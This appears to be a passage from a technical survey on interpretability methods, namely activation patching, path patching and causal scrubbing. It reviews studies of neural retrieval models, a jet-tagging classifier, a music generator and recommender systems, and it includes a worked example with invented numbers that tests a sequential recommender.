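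An explanation can include a step that has no effect on the model's output. For example, if a model always outputs "true", an explanation might include a component that first checks whether the input is prime. No swap changes the output, so both output-based tests accept the explanation. Local consistency rejects it if the component's activations do not show whether the input is prime. A simpler check is to ablate the parts that are important according to the explanation, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* did. Ablating this component would not change the output.

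Suppose two components each copy the input and the model outputs their average, but the explanation includes only one of them. In an ordinary run both copies agree, so each step is locally consistent. If the input is 4 and an interchange intervention changes the included component's activation to 10, the explanation predicts an output of 10, but the model outputs 7. Causal scrubbing also changes the output, because it runs the other component on a random input.

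Suppose five components each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the model outputs the majority answer. A false explanation could give these identical components different jobs: two check that the number is at least 5, two check that it is at most 10, and one checks both. Under this explanation, the answer is yes if at least four of the five components output yes. Changing one component never alters the answer in either the model or the explanation, so early versions of interchange interventions would accept the explanation.

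Causal scrubbing changes several components at once. With inputs of 1, 7 and 18, the model should answer yes a third of the time. Under the explanation, when the input is 7, the components that supposedly check for "at least 5" can run on 18 instead, but they actually output no on 18. The share of yes answers falls to 11/48, or about 23%. Newer versions of interchange interventions also change several components together and reject the explanation.

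Requiring an explanation to pass all three tests is the strictest standard, but not always the most useful one. If two mechanisms always produce the same output, describing one may be enough to predict the model's answers on ordinary inputs. But someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both.

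## Applying the methods to retrieval, physics and music models

Circuit discovery and causal scrubbing do not require a model that reads text. The circuits programme itself began with an image classifier. But the methods do require four things of any model:

- a graph in which researchers can replace one component's output and let the rest recompute
- matched pairs of inputs that differ in the property of interest and little else
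- a single number that measures the behaviour
- quantities that a person can name and, for causal scrubbing, a program can calculate for every input

Transformers for search, physics and music easily meet the first requirement because they are built from the same kinds of parts as language models. The other three usually take more work to meet. For example, changing one property of a song is much harder than changing one name in a sentence.

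### Heads that respond to repeated query words

A search engine scores documents by their relevance to a query and sorts them. Of the tasks in this section, retrieval is the closest to recommendation, which also scores and sorts many items.

*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) adapts activation patching to TAS-B, a ranking model with six layers, each with 12 attention heads. TAS-B turns the query and the document into separate vectors before comparing them. The researchers looked for the components that respond to how often a document contains a query word.

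For the query "average snowfall nyc", the researchers added "snowfall" to the end of one copy of a document and the filler word "a" to the other, so that the copies had the same length and their positions matched. They used the relevance score as the metric instead of the logit difference. Because some edits add relevant words and others remove them, they always patched from the document that should score higher into the one that should score lower.

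Patching in four heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) restored the whole difference in score, and ablating them made the ranking much worse. At the added word, the two earlier heads mostly attend to other copies of that word. Chen and colleagues suggested that these heads pass information about word frequency to the two later ones, but they did not test the connection.

The four heads had almost no effect on the least relevant tenth of documents. When the researchers replaced a query word with filler instead of adding one, they found no important heads. The heads therefore seem to strengthen existing evidence of relevance, which is a narrower role than counting query words in general. The patching procedure needed almost no changes, and most of the new work went into the input pairs. The study located components, but its account of what they compute relies mainly on attention patterns.

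*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a software package. It supports models like TAS-B, which read the query and document separately, and cross-encoders, which read them together. The first version offered activation patching, with path patching planned. In a demonstration on 1,000 texts, several heads in a cross-encoder responded consistently to added query words, but no single head stood out in a model that reads the two separately. The result for TAS-B was clearer, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues had selected the 100 queries whose scores changed most.

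### A word-matching formula inside a cross-encoder

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, went further and proposed a formula for what a 12-layer cross-encoder computes. They argue that it resembles BM25, a standard score that search engines used long before transformers:

BM25 = Σ IDF(t) × TF(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [TF(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)],

where the sum runs over the words t in the query. TF is the number of times the word appears in document d, and IDF is higher for rarer words. The length of the document is |d|, and avgdl is the average length. The constant b controls the penalty for long documents, and k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops helping. With k₁ = 1 and b = 0, for example, one, two and three occurrences of a word multiply its IDF by 1, 1.33 and 1.5.

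The researchers built one set of pairs by adding a query word to a document, and another by adding a word with a similar meaning. They then used path patching to work back from the relevance score, much as Wang and colleagues had worked back from the logits in the name task:

1. Four heads in layer 10 had the largest direct effects on the score. They read from the query tokens. Head 10.1 favours rare words, head 10.10 favours common ones, and the other two favour moderately rare words.
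2. Paths into these heads' values led to two heads, 8.10 and 9.11, that spread information from rarer query words to the rest of the query.
3. The paths also led to 13 "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8, which attend from query words to the same or similar words in the document.
4. The matching heads get their information mainly from the initial token vectors.

The model processed exact and similar words by nearly the same route. The heads' direct effects on the score correlated at 0.99 across the two sets of documents. Mean-ablating the matching heads lowered the average score from 5.15 to −4.39 for documents with an added query word, and from −2.00 to −4.61 for those with a similar word.

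The model also needs a measure of how rare each word is. Lu and colleagues found that the strongest single pattern in its table of token vectors had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF, a standard measure of word rarity. To test whether the model uses this pattern, they edited one query word's value to make the word look rarer. The score of a document consisting only of that word repeated rose more than that of a document repeating another query word. Making the word look more common had the opposite effect, though less smoothly.

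They then tested the whole account by using it to predict the model's scores:

score ≈ Σᵢ (αᵢrᵢ + βᵢmᵢ + γᵢrᵢmᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the rarity of query token i, estimated from the token vectors, and mᵢ is a weighted total of the matching heads' attention from that token to the document, with the weights set by linear regression. On held-out examples, the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's scores, so they explained about two thirds of the variation. Ordinary BM25 had a correlation of 0.42.

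The formula also did well on 12 other datasets, with a median correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. However, the researchers fitted new weights on these datasets for each query length, so they did not test one fixed formula. The formula was worse at ranking documents, averaging 0.45 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.51 for the cross-encoder and 0.53 for BM25.

Path patching again needed no changes. The new parts were the input pairs, the search for word rarity in the token vectors and the regression. The study tested an interpretation, but only partly. The regression shows that rarity and matching attention predict the score, but does not show that the model combines them this way. The edit to a word's rarity is stronger evidence because it changes the model itself. A test closer to causal scrubbing would swap the matching heads' outputs between documents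 with equal matching scores and check whether the relevance score stays the same.

The evidence that the matching heads adjust for document length is also unclear. In the main text, Lu and colleagues report that attention to matching words falls when they add irrelevant sentences, but in an appendix they report that it rises.

### Language models as relevance judges

One-word edits are less useful when relevance depends on what a document means. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a document answers a query, and measured the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Changing a few words was not enough to reverse the answer, so they replaced the whole relevant document with an irrelevant one and shortened both to the same length.

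Liu and colleagues used patching to select 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. Mean-ablating these heads lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.91 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Ablating 80 random heads had no effect. They conclude that the selected heads are necessary, but do not claim that the set is sufficient or that every head in it is needed.

The two documents differ in topic, style and vocabulary as well as relevance. Swapping one whole document for the other can therefore show which heads matter for the judgement, but not which property of the document each head responds to.

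### A particle-physics classifier

When protons collide in a particle accelerator, they can produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists use classifiers called jet taggers to work out what kind of particle started each jet. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that separates jets started by top quarks from those started by lighter quarks or gluons. It takes a list of up to 200 particles as input. It has 16 attention heads in four layers, followed by two layers that combine the particles' information into an answer.

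They trained the model five times with different random seeds. The average AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random background jet, was 0.979. They ranked the heads by zero ablation and chose the top six: 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.3.

The same six heads ranked highest for every seed, which Rai and Ganguly take as evidence that the circuit does not depend on the starting weights. This is surprising because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so even if every model learned the same mechanism, the head numbers should differ between seeds. The training runs may have had more in common than the different seeds suggest.

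With the other ten heads ablated, the six-head circuit had an AUC of 0.953. Rai and Ganguly describe this as 97.3% of the full model's performance, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the circuit recovers about 94% of the full model's improvement over guessing. They do not report the AUC with all 16 heads ablated, which would be a better baseline. That AUC could be fairly high, because a simple classifier trained on the model's initial particle vectors, before any attention, reached 0.918.

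They also tested 200 random sets of six heads. The average AUC was 0.869, and eight sets did at least as well as the chosen circuit, so the circuit is better than most sets of its size but not unique. To see what each head contributed, they added the six one at a time. Head 0.1 alone reached 0.868, and the AUC jumped from 0.909 to 0.947 when head 1.3 was added fifth. They acknowledge that this is not a true test of minimality, which would require a search such as ACDC.

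The corrupted input was the hardest part to transfer. Rai and Ganguly replaced each jet's particles with those of another jet from the same batch. Because half of the jets in the data came from top quarks, the corrupted jets looked much like the clean ones on average, with mean logit differences of 0.089 and 0.021.

This makes the patching scores hard to interpret. The usual formula divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, which here is only −0.068. Head 0.1 had an effect of +4.25, on a scale where 1 normally means full recovery, but this corresponds to lowering the logit difference by only about 0.29. The model's average logit difference is about 3.7 for top-quark jets and −2.5 for the others. The six effects kept their signs when the researchers shuffled whole jets instead, but that method also leaves the mixture of jets unchanged.

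They rejected random noise because it made the model confidently classify every jet as background. Pairing each top-quark jet with a background jet of similar mass and momentum would match the name task more closely.

Rai and Ganguly describe head 0.1 as the main source of information, the three layer-1 heads as relays and head 3.3 as the readout. Patching head 0.1 changed the later heads' outputs more than patching head 0.2 did. However, Rai and Ganguly measured only the size of those changes, not whether they affected the classification.

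To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict a known quantity from a network's activations. Physicists have standard measures of how far a jet splits into two or three smaller sprays. A top quark normally produces three, two of which come from a particle called a W boson. On new jets, the best probe for a two-spray measure, C₂, explained 94.5% of the variation, compared with 80.4% for the best three-spray measure. The researchers infer that the model mainly recognises the W boson's decay.

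That interpretation is plausible, and physics helps by supplying precise quantities to test. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Zero ablation and circuit tests were easy to apply to the jet tagger, though the study's claims about what the heads compute remain mostly untested. Researchers could test them by swapping a head's activations between jets with the same two-spray measure.

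### Musical style

In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) looked for the components that control style in YuE2, a model that turns lyrics and a style description into a song. YuE2 first writes a score as text, then generates music tokens, and finally turns the tokens into audio. They used the same lyrics in five styles: pop, metal, funk, blues and country.

Songs in different styles soon have different notes, so their positions no longer match. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the model the same partly written score twice, once with a style description and once without, so any difference between the runs came from the description. They measured style in the finished audio with CLAP, a model that scores how well a recording matches a text.

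Removing the description from one stage at a time showed that about 76% of its effect came from writing the score and 23% from generating music tokens. Within the score, the directions that represented a style changed from one position to another, and so did the most important components. The researchers therefore combined the differences across positions:

δ = Σₚ KLₚ Δaₚ / Σₚ KLₚ.

Here Δaₚ is the change in a component's activation at position p when the model receives the style description, and KLₚ is how much the description changes the model's prediction at p. This gives more weight to positions where style affects what comes next. They averaged δ over the lyrics, then selected the components whose differences pushed the residual stream most strongly towards the style.

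Each style's circuit for the score contained only 392 MLP neurons, or 0.23% of the total, but it contained 168 of the model's 448 attention heads, which is more than a third.

To test the circuits, the researchers removed all style descriptions and added the stored differences to the selected components while the model generated new songs. They also steered the music-token stage in a similar way. The table shows how many of 150 songs matched the intended style according to CLAP and to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was given the audio but not the intended style.

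| Method | CLAP | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No style description | 30 | 30 |
| Random components, with changes of the same size | 34 | 33 |
| Style description | 113 | 111 |
| Circuit | 133 | 126 |

The random control shows that the choice of components matters. Results from human listeners were less favourable to the circuit. In a preliminary test with 11 people, listeners chose the song made with a style description as the best match in 27 of 43 comparisons outside pop, and the circuit's song in 14.

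Steering also works without a circuit. In a smaller test of 70 songs, adding one combined direction to the residual stream during the score stage produced 60 matches as measured by CLAP. Steering the circuit's individually selected components produced 65 on the same measure, a modest improvement.

Ablation supported the role of the neurons. Zeroing them shifted the model's predictions away from the styled version by about 80% as much as removing the description did, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result for attention heads was less informative because zeroing random heads also changed the output substantially.

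Ablation and steering also worked on music, but Yu and colleagues had to develop new ways to pair the inputs, combine positions and measure the result. They found components that can produce a style when changed. They left tracing the connections between these components to future work, and did not test what each one computes, such as whether a particular head controls the key or the rhythm.

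## Applying the methods to recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which films, songs or products to show a user, usually by scoring the items and ranking them by score. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have mapped a circuit in a recommender or run causal scrubbing on one. But researchers have found interpretable features inside recommenders and changed them to shift the recommendations. How much further they could go depends partly on the type of recommender.

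### Three designs as computational graphs

Matrix factorisation, one of the simplest designs, learns one vector for each user and one for each item. The score for user u and item i is the product of the two vectors,

score = Σₖ uₖvₖ,

where uₖ and vₖ are the k-th numbers in each. If a user's vector is (2, −1) and a film's is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 1 = 5. In a computational graph, the nodes would be the numbers in the two vectors and their products, with edges leading from each pair of numbers to its product and from there to the score.

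Circuit discovery can reveal little about this graph. No later layer takes the products as input, so a researcher can calculate each one's contribution without an experiment. The individual numbers in the vectors also have no fixed meaning, because rotating all the user and item vectors together changes the numbers but not the scores. Some recommenders replace the dot product with a small neural network, which adds a few layers of neurons to the graph.

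Sequential recommenders are much closer to language models. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item a user will choose from the ordered list of their previous choices, with items in place of tokens. The nodes would be the attention heads and feed-forward layers (the equivalent of MLPs) at each position in the history, and the edges would run from each component to the later ones that use its output. As in GPT-2, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

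SASRec scores an item by multiplying the item's vector by the model's state at the last position. The difference between two items' scores can therefore replace the logit difference, and the existing search algorithms should need few changes. *RecRec*, a 2026 paper on sequential recommendation, points out that such models read the prediction directly from a single vector representing the user, and treats this as a limitation of the models. It also matters for patching, because replacing that vector always transfers the whole recommendation and so doesn't show how the model built it.

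*A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) explains that BERT4Rec, a related model, adds a mask token to the end of the history and predicts the item that belongs there. Every position can attend to every other, so changing the last item can change the activations at every position. This makes it harder to separate the last item's influence from that of the rest of the history.

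Other recommenders generate their answer piece by piece. *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes one called TIGER, which converts each item's vector into a short sequence of codes and trains a model to generate them. The nodes and edges are the same as in a language model, but one item spans several tokens. If two films have the codes (12, 7, 40) and (12, 9, 3), the first code doesn't reveal which film the model prefers. A researcher would need to compare the logits for 7 and 9 at the second position, or add up the log probabilities of all three codes for each film.

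Some recommenders are language models that write out their reasoning. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (Le, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies one that analyses the user and then the item, compares the two and gives a rating. A circuit graph of this model needs edges that pass through the written words, because the model reads them before writing more. When Le and colleagues replaced the comparison with filler of the same length, the rating probabilities changed 3.3 to 5.1 times as much as when they replaced either analysis. This experiment shows which text affects the rating but does not identify the components involved. They also used attention patterns to score each head's importance to the reasoning, but these patterns do not show that changing a head would change the rating.

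### What researchers have changed inside recommenders

Several other studies intervene on a model's internal values and measure the effect on its output. Their evidence is causal, but none traces the edges between components or tests whether a small subgraph is enough to produce the recommendations.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained two small transformers, BERT4Rec and GPTRec (which closely resembles SASRec), on users' histories of films and songs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of the first layer. Some features responded mainly to horror films, Japanese anime or films from the 1980s, although neither transformer had received genre information.

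For each genre in the MovieLens-20M film dataset, GPTRec's best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.44 on average, compared with 0.20 for its best-matching neuron. Part of this gap may come from choosing the best of 2,048 features but only 64 neurons. The features' correlations varied by genre, from 0.71 for horror to 0.29 for crime.

They then changed the features for five genres at the last position in each history. Raising a feature's value always increased that genre's share of the top ten recommendations. Changes of less than 2 in either direction usually reduced ranking accuracy by less than 10%. Larger changes are weaker evidence of how the model normally works, since a value of 5 exceeds most real ones and the autoencoder never produces negative values. GPTRec has only six attention heads, so someone looking for a circuit could test all 64 possible sets of heads.

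The clearest study of a bias concerns popularity. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied SASRec on the MovieLens-1M film dataset and the Last.fm music dataset:

1. They took each user's history and replaced every item with a random popular one, then made a second version with random unpopular items.
2. They ran both versions through SASRec and a sparse autoencoder attached to its final layer.
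3. They found the features whose activations differed most between the two versions.
4. On real histories, they weakened the features linked to popular items and strengthened those linked to unpopular ones.

The table compares this with adding random noise to the features. The accuracy measure is NDCG@10, which is higher when the item the user chose appears nearer the top of the list. The Gini index is 0 when the system shows every item equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate.

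| Dataset and version | Accuracy | Recommendations from the unpopular group | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, unchanged | 0.117 | 49.2% | 0.749 |
| MovieLens, features changed | 0.111 | 62.4% | 0.668 |
| MovieLens, random noise | 0.111 | 54.9% | 0.739 |
| Last.fm, unchanged | 0.625 | 87.2% | 0.586 |
| Last.fm, features changed | 0.604 | 91.5% | 0.483 |
| Last.fm, random noise | 0.602 | 86.3% | 0.588 |

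In a separate test, switching off the features linked to popular items lowered the Gini index, and switching off those linked to unpopular items raised it. These features therefore affect how evenly the system shows items. They may not represent popularity itself, because popular films can also differ from obscure ones in age, genre and language. The paired histories would be useful for circuit discovery because they have the same length and their positions match.

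For recommenders that compare user and item vectors, an autoencoder that rebuilds the vectors accurately can still change the recommendations. An error of 0.5 in one number has no effect if the user's matching number is 0, but an error of 0.1 changes the score by 1 if the matching number is 10. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added a second term to the training objective:

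L = average of (s − s̃)²,

where s is the recommender's original score for a user and an item, and s̃ is its score using the rebuilt vectors. Without this term, the rebuilt vectors reproduced the original recommendation lists poorly.

The method was applied to matrix factorisation and a small neural recommender. In the matrix factorisation model for films, the 50 films that most activated the horror feature were all horror films. Only 52% of the top 50 for the crime feature were labelled as crime films, though the others may include unlabelled crime films. Another feature responded to popularity.

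The researchers also strengthened a genre feature in Bob Dylan's item vector, which put him in the top 30 recommendations for people who mainly listened to metal. In matrix factorisation, adding a direction d to an item's vector changes the item's score for a user with vector u by u · d, so this result follows from the arithmetic. The experiment shows that the features can control recommendations, but not why the model would normally recommend Dylan.

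Changing features can also have little effect. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) found six features linked to women's clothing in a model of Amazon fashion purchases. Women's products made up 53% of recommendations for 50 users. Multiplying the features by 1.5 raised this share to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. Scaling six unrelated features would show how much of this shift was specific to women's clothing.

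### Personalisation in language models

Some studies of language models look for the components that adapt an answer to a particular person. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines in a user's style. They gave each head h the score

PCS(h) = L(model without h) − L(model),

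where L is the average loss on the user's own answers or writing. A high score means that the model predicts them less well without the head.

The highest-scoring heads differed greatly between users. The models could be personalising through different heads for different people, or each ranking could be noisy. Splitting one user's examples in half and comparing the two rankings would help distinguish these explanations. The score can also pick out heads that help with writing in general, because it does not subtract the damage that removing a head causes when the model has no information about the user.

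*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts in which one prompt contains clues about the user's identity and the other is neutral. The prompts may differ in length, so the paper patches only the residual stream at the last position. This narrows the search to certain layers. Recommenders that take written user profiles as input could use the same approach.

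A recommender may also represent a user's tastes without using them. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, studied a language model that predicts film ratings from a written profile of the user and a description of the film. They changed the model's activations to make a fan of romance films look like a fan of crime films. A probe's estimate that the user preferred crime rose from 6.4% to 100%, but the predicted ratings for crime films fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984. At every layer they tried, the average rank of crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330.

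The probe reading was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had added the same difference between groups that the probe was trained to detect. The unchanged rankings are more informative. The profile mostly raised or lowered the model's predicted ratings for every film. The model did no better than chance at distinguishing a film the user had chosen from 99 others, while an older method trained to rank items placed the chosen film above about 81% of the others. Researchers should check that a model personalises its rankings before searching for the circuit responsible.

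### An illustrative scrubbing test

The following example uses invented histories and numbers. It tests the simple explanation that a SASRec-type film recommender **recommends what usually follows the last item**. This is a natural first guess because Kang and McAuley designed SASRec to combine a long memory with the ability to rely on only a few past actions.

To find the components involved, a researcher could use this pair of histories:

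- **Clean:** *Heat*, *Alien*, *Toy Story*
- **Corrupted:** *Heat*, *Alien*, *The Matrix*

The measure is the model's score for *Toy Story 2* minus its score for *The Matrix Reloaded*. Patching would show which components carry information about the last film, but not whether the earlier films matter, because they are the same in both histories.

Causal scrubbing can test that claim. The interpretation graph has three steps:

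last item → usual successor → recommendation

The usual successor is the item that most often comes next in the training data, so a program can find it by counting. Suppose that both *Toy Story* and *A Bug's Life* usually precede *Toy Story 2*. If the reference is the clean history and the user did go on to watch *Toy Story 2*, the explanation permits these swaps:

| Part of the input | Where the replacement can come from | Example |
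|---|---|---|
| Earlier items | Any history of the same length | *Titanic*, *Fargo* |
| Last item | Any history whose last item has the same usual successor | *A Bug's Life* |
| Correct answer | Any history with the same next item | *Toy Story 2* |

The scrubbed model might therefore run on the history *Titanic*, *Fargo* and *A Bug's Life*, and it should still favour *Toy Story 2*. In SASRec, earlier positions never receive information about the last item, so the researcher can make these swaps by joining parts of two histories and running the model normally.

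This tests which information the model uses, but not which components use it. A more specific explanation might be that the feed-forward layers look up the successor and the attention heads contribute nothing useful. To test that, the researcher would keep the last item and replace the heads' outputs at its position with their outputs from a random history.

Suppose the model gives a probability for every film, and the loss is the negative log probability of the film the user watched next. If the average loss is 5.8 for the original model, 6.4 for the scrubbed model and 8.3 with shuffled labels, then

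loss recovered = (6.4 − 8.3) / (5.8 − 8.3) × 100% = 76%.

### Opposite errors for different users

The 76% could hide two very different groups of users. Suppose half the users watch film series in order, half have varied histories, and the shuffled loss is 8.3 for both groups.

| Users | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series viewers | 5.0 | 4.6 | 112% |
| Varied viewers | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6% |
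| Average | 5.8 | 6.4 | 76% |

For varied viewers, the explanation leaves out almost everything useful the model does. For series viewers, scrubbing improves the predictions, which suggests the model normally uses earlier films in a way that makes its predictions worse. The explanation is incomplete for both groups, but the errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Researchers can report the loss for each group and compare the original and scrubbed outputs for each history. The useful groups may not be obvious beforehand. Rai and colleagues' grouping method could suggest some, but researchers should check them on new users.

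### Popularity and taste

Popular films are more likely to follow any film, so a model can appear to know the usual successor when it mainly knows what is popular. Suppose that predicting every film in proportion to its overall popularity gives a loss of 7.3. That prediction ignores the user's history completely but recovers 40% on the scale above. Using it as the zero point instead gives

(7.3 − 6.4) / (7.3 − 5.8) × 100% = 60%.

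Changing the baseline does not deal with correlations inside the swaps. *Toy Story* and *A Bug's Life* have the same usual successor, but both are popular animated films for children. A model that responds only to these other shared properties would also pass the test.

The researcher can check for this by replacing the last film with one of the same genre and similar popularity, but after which viewers usually watch a different film. If the loss rises from 6.4 to 7.2, the film that usually comes next matters. If it rises only to 6.5, genre and popularity explain most of the result.

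The alternatives in a ranking test should also be about as popular as the correct answer. In Mamie and van den Bergh's test, the films that users had chosen averaged 81.6 interactions in the training data, compared with 41.9 for the alternatives. Ranking by popularity alone therefore placed the chosen film above about 70% of the alternatives. Matching on popularity helps on average, but it cannot separate popularity from taste for someone who has only watched popular films.

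### Too few matching histories

Testing the explanation about the last item requires only another history whose last item has the same usual successor. For explanations that involve more of the history, matches quickly become scarce. Before filtering, the Amazon fashion data that Alfasi and colleagues used contained about 9.1 million interactions between 1.1 million users and 199,000 products, or about eight per user. That gives about 8 million pairs of consecutive products, but almost 40 billion ordered pairs are possible, so most never occur.

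Joining parts of different histories partly solves this problem, because a recommender will accept any list of items. However, the joined history may be one that no real person would have, and the model may respond to it unusually. Researchers can compare results on joined and real histories wherever enough real matches exist. Matching by genre or series rather than exact item gives more matches but tests a less specific claim. Some items will still have no match, so the results should include the share of swaps that changed the item.

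### Knowledge stored in item vectors

SASRec may not need any attention head or feed-forward layer to connect *Toy Story* with its sequel. The residual stream carries the last item's vector to the output, where the model takes its dot product with every film's vector. If the vectors are (2, 1) for *Toy Story*, (3, 1) for *Toy Story 2* and (0, 2) for *Heat*, this direct path alone gives *Toy Story 2* a score of 7 and *Heat* a score of 2.

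A circuit search could then return little more than the edge from the input to the output. That circuit would be correct, but it would not explain what the vectors represent. The researcher can first ablate the direct path separately and measure how much of the behaviour depends on it. If most of it does, the researcher can split the vectors into features using a method like that of Arviv and colleagues, then swap one feature at a time between items. The method's autoencoder may leave out something important, so the researcher should also test the part of each vector that it fails to rebuild.

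### Data shaped by earlier recommendations

Recommenders often learn from choices that an earlier version influenced. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* describes how a system recommends items, collects users' responses and then retrains on them. If people usually watch *Toy Story 2* after *Toy Story*, it may be because they want to watch it next, or because the service put it at the top of the screen.

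The explanation of the model could be right whether the data reflect people's preferences or the old recommendations, since it concerns what usually follows in the data. A high test score doesn't show that the model has learned what people prefer, because the test data can have the same bias, and the model can then score well by reproducing the old recommendations.

A company that runs a recommender can respond by showing a small share of users randomly chosen items and repeating the test on their choices. It can also record which items each user saw, so that researchers can tell rejected items from those that never appeared. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* proposes a correction during training, but this produces a different model and does not explain the existing one. Researchers using public data that record only what people chose have no reliable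 response yet.
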